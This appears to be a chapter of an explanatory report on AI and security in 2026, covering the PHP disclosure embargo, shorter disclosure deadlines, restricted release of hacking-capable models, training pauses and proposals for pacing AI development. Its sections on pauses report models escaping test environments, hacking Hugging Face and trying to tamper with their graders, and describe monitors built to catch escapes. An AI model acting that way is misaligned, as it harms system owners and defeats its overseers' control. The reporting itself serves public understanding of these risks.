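Even a hint can be enough to find a flaw before a fix is public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents did this with little more than a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Attackers can learn even more from a fix by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Silvanovich thinks it is reasonable to assume that they can do this almost immediately.

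### The PHP embargo of October 2026

In early August 2026, the security firm Calif found the PHP flaw using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Google's security company Wiz independently found both that flaw and a related one. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says instead that Wiz helped verify the discovery. In both accounts, OpenAI and a Google company kept the flaw secret while PHP's maintainers prepared a fix.

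Both flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The fix changed about 200 files. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, writes that secrecy held for about ten weeks before breaking down in the last few days.

| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 16 | A researcher tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds a flaw that night |
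| Saturday 17 | Chainguard receives the full details and helps to test the fixes |
| Tuesday 20 | Reference numbers for the flaws appear on forums, and Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| Wednesday 21, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes repaired copies of PHP |
| Wednesday 21, 14:00 UTC | PHP's maintainers release the official fixes, a day earlier than planned |

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release. He said his company had found the flaw with an AI model and a basic prompt, much about it was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. He argued that coordinated disclosure rules allow early release once attacks begin. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Lorenc said he had immediately notified the group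 of companies working on the flaws, but Adermann said Chainguard had not contacted the PHP team.

Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe could never last. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and the mass attacks began shortly after the official fixes. This timing supports Lorenc's view that attackers were already interested. It also suggests that most attackers respond more to the release of a fix than to a rumour, which is a reason not to release a fix while others are still preparing theirs.

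Chainguard did the opposite of deferring. Close to 100 companies were holding back, and it acted on its own estimate that waiting had become more dangerous than releasing. An embargo that large has the structure of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 companies independently has a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Telling fewer companies would reduce that figure, but those left out would be unprotected on the day of release. After the PHP episode, OpenAI proposed a compromise, which Zorz (2026) describes in Help Net Security. The software's maintainers would decide who hears first, based on each organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and how well it can keep a secret. Each would receive only the details it needs to do its job. OpenAI concedes that even limited details can give a flaw away. This happened on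 the night of 16 October, when Chainguard discovered the PHP flaw after a tip that something was coming.

### Shorter deadlines

Three weeks after the PHP release, two of the best-known finders cut their deadlines.

| | Until November 2026 | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix | 90 days in all from 13 November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
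| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |

Both gave rediscovery as a reason. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days because it no longer believes that a published fix keeps the flaw obscure. It stopped making the deadline depend on whether the owner has fixed the flaw because it now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

Project Zero had first consulted the companies that receive most of its reports. They warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that engineers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delay has some short-term benefit, which is why the reduction takes more than a year, but Project Zero still intends to reach 30 days.

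When several parties can find the same flaw, the shortest deadline determines how soon someone can publish it. If Anthropic and Project Zero both report a serious flaw to its owner in March 2027, Anthropic can publish after 30 days, and Project Zero's 60-day limit would then give the owner no extra time. A finder that wanted to give the owner longer would have to persuade the other to wait.

Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and Project Zero has made rare exceptions for flaws in computer chips. Flaws in AI models may also need exceptions. Google took about 90 days to respond to Carlini and colleagues' report, and OpenAI took slightly longer. Under a 30-day or 45-day deadline without an exception, the paper would have appeared while both companies' models were still vulnerable to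 the attack.

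## Restricted release of hacking-capable models, 2026

An AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so its developer has to decide who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the decision. Little more than a week later he announced that OpenAI would offer a hacking model of its own only to vetted users.

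OpenAI's restraint does not seem to have been deference to Anthropic, because OpenAI had started vetting users for security work two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and it restricted much less than Anthropic did. An outsider could easily mistake it for deference, since OpenAI criticised Anthropic's restriction on the record and then held back.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
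| February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security workers |
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| April | OpenAI limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 30 April | Altman announces that GPT-5.5-Cyber will go to vetted defenders first |
| 7 May | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
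| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use, alongside Mythos 5 |
| By mid-June | A government order leads Anthropic to suspend both models |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 23 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with less hacking ability |
| 4 November | Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the model's weights |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

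When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times.

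Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to repair their systems first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 founding partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with Anthropic on the day of the announcement.

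Anthropic also said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test the safeguards on a less capable model first. It did not make wide release conditional on what rivals did.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 22 April. He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head, and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

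The joke had the money going the wrong way, because Anthropic had offered its partners $100 million in free use. But they would have to pay once the credits ran out, and a company that gets early access to a model may well remain a customer. Axios later pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access lets AI companies, including OpenAI, help decide which defenders get the best tools.

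Altman attacked Anthropic's motives and objected that few people would benefit. He didn't say in the reported remarks that Mythos Preview was harmless, so the remarks are only indirect evidence that he considered it less risky than Anthropic did.

On 30 April he announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to vetted defenders. TechCrunch's headline was "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too".

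### What each company held back

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company did not intend the first preview to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5 itself, which anyone could already use. OpenAI offered three levels of access and showed how they differed with an example based on a published flaw:

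1. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable.
2. GPT-5.5 for verified defenders writes the attack, together with a practice server to try it on. It refuses to run the attack against a live system.
3. GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it against a live system. OpenAI meant this level for specialists whose clients have authorised them to attack their systems as a test.

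Safeguards continue to block some requests from vetted users, such as help with stealing passwords or spreading malware.

| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | No access to Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |
| Verified defenders | No separate level | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals |
| Fullest access | More than 50 organisations, mostly chosen by Anthropic | Defenders of critical infrastructure who pass stricter checks |

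Anthropic's restriction was far stricter. It withheld a whole model from the public, including people who wanted it for ordinary programming, while OpenAI withheld only the version with the fewest refusals. OpenAI had also said in April that it was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* describes this as the opposite of Anthropic's approach.

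OpenAI's closest equivalent to Mythos Preview was therefore GPT-5.5, which it released to everyone about two weeks after Anthropic's warning. If OpenAI had been deferring to Anthropic's judgment that such models were too dangerous for the public, it would have withheld GPT-5.5.

### Why OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's existing programme explains the restriction on GPT-5.5-Cyber better than anything Anthropic did. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* dates the programme to February. In April OpenAI used it for GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model of the same kind. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited group because the model was "more permissive" than the standard one. That reason applied equally to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

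The programme reflected OpenAI's own assessment of the risk. The company had rated GPT-5.4's hacking ability "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that also contains its exit clause, so it released the model with added protections. A version that refuses less has less of that protection, and vetting users partly makes up for the loss. OpenAI would probably have restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

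Customer demand explains why the model existed, because security companies test their clients' defences by attacking them, and ordinary models kept refusing to help. That demand doesn't explain why OpenAI limited access, since it could have sold an unrestricted version to more customers. But OpenAI gave up little by vetting customers, because most defenders could do their work with the other two levels of access.

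Government pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI wrote that conversations with federal and state security officials had informed its approach. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that the White House was then discussing executive actions that could change the government's role in releasing models. Such discussions give a company good reason to look careful, but no order or formal request concerning GPT-5.5-Cyber is publicly known.

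The two companies therefore held back mostly independently of each other in April and May. Anthropic's alarm may have led OpenAI to widen its programme more slowly, but no internal messages or interviews show this.

OpenAI's silence about Anthropic is weak evidence by itself that it wasn't following Anthropic's example, since a company that has mocked a rival's restriction has more reason than most to hide that it is copying it. But OpenAI's policy was older than the mockery. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because Altman had promised broader access than Anthropic's and OpenAI provided it. He was less consistent in suggesting that talk of danger was a sales technique, since OpenAI was also telling customers that its most permissive model needed special checks.

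In 2019 Buck Shlegeris told Connor Leahy that laboratories would stop pausing if they faced ridicule for it. Anthropic faced ridicule from the head of its main competitor but kept the restriction for another seven weeks. Its approach then became more like OpenAI's. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 6 October it announced three levels of access for security workers and moved Project Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic had promised safeguards and a programme for verified professionals in April, so these changes don't show that it copied OpenAI.

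### Whether Mythos Preview was dangerous enough

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, mainly because of its results on simulated attacks with many stages. One simulation has 32 steps and ends with the takeover of a company's network. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. According to Axios, Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to tell which of the two is better.

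The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The most thorough outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It distinguishes between two steps an attacker must complete, finding a flaw and exploiting it (turning it into a working attack).

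Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about fifteen tests into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits, largely because of its results on newer and harder tests. Some people had thought the models equal because they had seen scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version that Project Glasswing's members received.

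The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

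Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that if everyone had them, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision to be cautious. It is less clear that Anthropic had to withhold the whole model, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and no catastrophe had followed. Sceptics made that argument at the time, though it would be stronger if GPT-5.5 had been as good at writing exploits as Anthropic's model.

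By late June the two companies' models looked closer in ability. On the Monday after that month's G7 summit, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test called CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. In CyberGym, a model is given descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and must write code that triggers each one. The difference in scores is about 27 flaws, which could be chance. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the test's ceiling, partly because some descriptions are too vague. The scores show that both models are very good at reproducing known flaws, but they are weak evidence of which would be more useful in a complete attack.

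Even a justified restriction works only for a limited time. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes an AISI analysis which found that the best models with public weights performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, models as good as Mythos Preview would be available to download between August and November 2026, though AISI found a somewhat longer gap for long, multi-step attacks.

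### The government takes over part of the decision

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the US government stopped the release within about a week. Axios describes the measure as an export control that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on OpenAI's next release, says the government forced Anthropic to suspend both models for all customers. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, but neither gives this explanation.

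The suspension fails the first condition for deference, because Anthropic could no longer choose to sell the models. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public and put it on sale. The order applied whether or not Anthropic found the government's worries convincing, and it didn't depend on OpenAI's opinion of the model.

Two weeks after the suspension, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned to general use a few days later. The restraint was compulsory and ended when the government relented. No known change in the models, the evidence about them or any rival's conduct explains the timing better.

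On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It limited access to about 20 government-approved organisations, which it said the government had requested. OpenAI had placed the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its "critical" threshold for hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws and parts of attacks but did not build a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government control over access to become the norm.

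OpenAI's restriction was closer to deference than Anthropic's suspension was, because OpenAI seems to have thought wider access acceptable and held back at the government's request. It could have refused, but the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI could expect an order if it said no. Enrico Fermi was in a similar position in 1940, when he kept his carbon measurement secret at the request of the head of his department. OpenAI was yielding to an authority, and there is no sign that Anthropic's judgment of the risk influenced its decision.

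The restrictions are also poor evidence of how dangerous the models were. OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic was still fighting the export controls, although the two companies' models had nearly the same CyberGym scores. Axios could not determine why the government treated them differently, but mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. The White House did not reply to Axios's questions.

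Government control also makes later restraint harder to interpret. In April, outsiders could compare what Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to withhold. Once officials were approving the customers, outsiders could no longer tell from a narrow release what the company itself believed, and a company that would have been equally careful without being asked could not prove it.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

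No American order applied to Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its models. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. The company said it had first deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of how Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability. Moonshot had noticed that its models got better at exploiting security flaws with longer training, though it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the ability to computer security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

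To measure the effect, it trained another version without the cuts and gave both the same test. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for two other models as well:

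| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the new model was still far better at hacking. It scored below DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have scored above it without the cuts.

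A developer that publishes a model's weights has few ways to limit hacking besides removing the relevant training data. It can train the model to refuse, but AISI notes that users can often undo this easily. When the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to the US standards agency NIST. A model trained to refuse can still have the ability to hack, whereas removing the data reduces that ability. Someone with the weights could presumably teach the model the missing skills, but would have to supply the training data and computing power.

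Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to Maier, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that hacking ability should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders check old software that security experts rarely look at.

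Moonshot compared its model with what its rivals had already made public, and these reasons do not include its rivals' caution or their opinion of the danger. EleutherAI made a similar distinction in 2021, when it declined to publish a language model of unprecedented size but was willing to publish copies of what others had built. Moonshot held back partly because of its own view of the risk, so this is a case of parallel restraint.

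Moonshot's rivals could still affect what it publishes. By late October Fable 5 had been back on sale for more than three months, so it could count as one of the closed models that K3.1 Pro was behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their best hacking models from the public all year, Moonshot's own standard would have required it to cut more or wait longer, even if it thought Anthropic's warnings were exaggerated.

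Moonshot also had unstated reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to find a test's answers online. About a week before the announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools that find flaws. The proposal was still open for public comment, so it did not bind Moonshot. Moonshot had probably removed the data before the proposal appeared, because a long period of training followed the removal.

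Anyone with the weights can test how well the released model hacks, but outsiders would also need the original version to check how much ability the company removed.

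## Training pauses and the call to slow down together, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted who could use their finished hacking models. In the summer of 2026 both companies also interrupted the training of new models, and by December senior people at each were asking the whole industry to slow down. The two companies agreed about the danger much more than OpenAI and the people who rebuilt GPT-2 had, but neither promised to slow down even if the other did not.

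### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of every important developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No major developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

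In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 and asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

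That is a good objection to a pause for alignment research. It is weaker against the letter's other purpose of giving developers time to agree on shared safety rules and governments time to set up regulators, because neither task required dangerous models. More than three years later, Amodei signed a statement that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. Some of those tools might have existed if companies had started on them in 2023. OpenAI's staff had made a similar case for practising early with GPT-2, because they expected new habits to take years to form.

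### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up.

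Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and senior people at Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

Signing the statement committed nobody to anything, since it includes no limit, date or promise by any company. It calls for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment, writing that labs should start designing the mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao, an EleutherAI co-founder who now worked at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

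### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Also in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to Amodei, the models attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them.

Developers train a modern model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks such as writing code in simulated environments, and the training software rewards success. Both companies' pauses concerned RL. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe them.

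| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 August | 31 August |
| Reasons given | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking ability | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, or acted without permission on the live internet, during security tests |
| Training paused | RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks |
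| Still on hold when announced | The largest planned RL run and many smaller jobs | Some high-risk environments |

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research environments from the internet and extend its monitoring. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm or pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. The company also paused security tests of its unreleased models.

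News reports put OpenAI's pause in August, when the company announced it. But on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The dates are compatible if they meant the longer hold on the largest run, which had no restart date on 18 August and could easily have lasted into September. Or they may have meant a separate pause.

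The delay to OpenAI's products was short. The company released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, according to the dates in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. One was Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who also hoped that companies would act next time before "any absurd loss of control events". In their own accounts, the companies refer mainly to their accidents. Each restarted most of its training once it had made its own repairs, and neither said it was waiting for the other, so the pauses look like parallel restraint.

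OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face did prompt Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and convinced Anthropic that it needed to strengthen its sealed test environments. This was persuasion rather than deference, because OpenAI's accident had given Anthropic new evidence.

Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to disclose such a pause. Google and Meta employees had signed the statement, but by then neither company had announced a pause in training.

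Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she says pacing means that labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that measure, two weeks may be too long or far too short, depending on the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each judged for itself when it had done enough.

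### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that nobody could stop AI or even slow it much, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. In September 2026 he wrote that companies had to slow down.

He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought every frontier developer should act as though the incident had happened to it.

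His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggests METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
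2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government help because of competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This made Anthropic easier for evaluators to inspect but didn't slow it down, because Amodei left limits on the pace of development to the second step. He also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training. He hoped a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, while the United States kept its lead.

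Amodei's plan makes more sense if he doubts that his rivals are acting on the danger than if he thinks they underestimate it. If they underestimated it, the remedy would be evidence, but he proposed a way for companies that already shared a worry to check whether the others were acting on it.

### Agreement without commitment

OpenAI's leaders said much the same about the danger. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Altman as saying that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum".

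Altman responded to Amodei's point about competition law by saying that OpenAI would not wait for a legal waiver, an exchange that later featured in the consumers' lawsuit. He also told a Salesforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). That principle is hard to reconcile with the exit clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

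Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also favoured slowing down in principle. A Google researcher who signed the employees' statement named him among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. But in February, Semafor reported that he and Amodei both suggested no single company could slow development without regulators.

Bostrom and colleagues described a deferring actor as one who complies in action and defies in thought. OpenAI and Anthropic did nearly the opposite, accepting each other's warnings and mostly carrying on. In the week Pachocki published his warning, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, announced that it had built an automated research intern, and said that an even stronger model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic carried on too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心,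 points out that charts Anthropic published in December end with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The last is clearly more capable than the best model Anthropic was selling.

Either company may still have gone more slowly than it could have. Outsiders cannot tell, because they don't know how fast it would have gone otherwise.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said nobody there yet had a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, doubted the companies' sincerity, recalling that technology firms have often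 said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

The US government objected to slowing down at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a reason against an American pause without China, but it doesn't address proposals that would include China. One of these, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a coalition led by both countries. China might not join, and the July statement called for tools that would make it worth finding out.

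### Pachocki's limit

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) made the more concrete suggestion that developers agree on limits their models must not cross until safety methods had improved. He based the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and had featured in the argument over GPT-2.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token,

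log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short line of code probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is about 1.03 and its perplexity about 2.8. A better model that gives the same tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 has a log-perplexity of 0.73 and a perplexity of 2.1.

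OpenAI published scores for its models at the end of pretraining, measured on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The perplexities here follow from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Where OpenAI places it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
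| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities" expected |

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would need nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate, but only about five months at the newer one. The trend could change again, but it explains why Pachocki was in a hurry.

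*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Further limits and milestones would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to work less well as models improve. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses software to check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

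Stanciuc points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki gave a range of scores at which he expects surprises but did not propose stopping before it. The milestone is also vague, since companies could disagree about whether a new monitoring method is good enough. As with the promises made in Seoul in 2024, a company that thinks the danger is small could decide early that the condition has been met.

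Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the need for shared measures outweighed this commercial disadvantage. The disclosure could also have reduced safety, because in the 2013 race model teams usually take less care when they know one another's abilities.

### Why the scores do not compare

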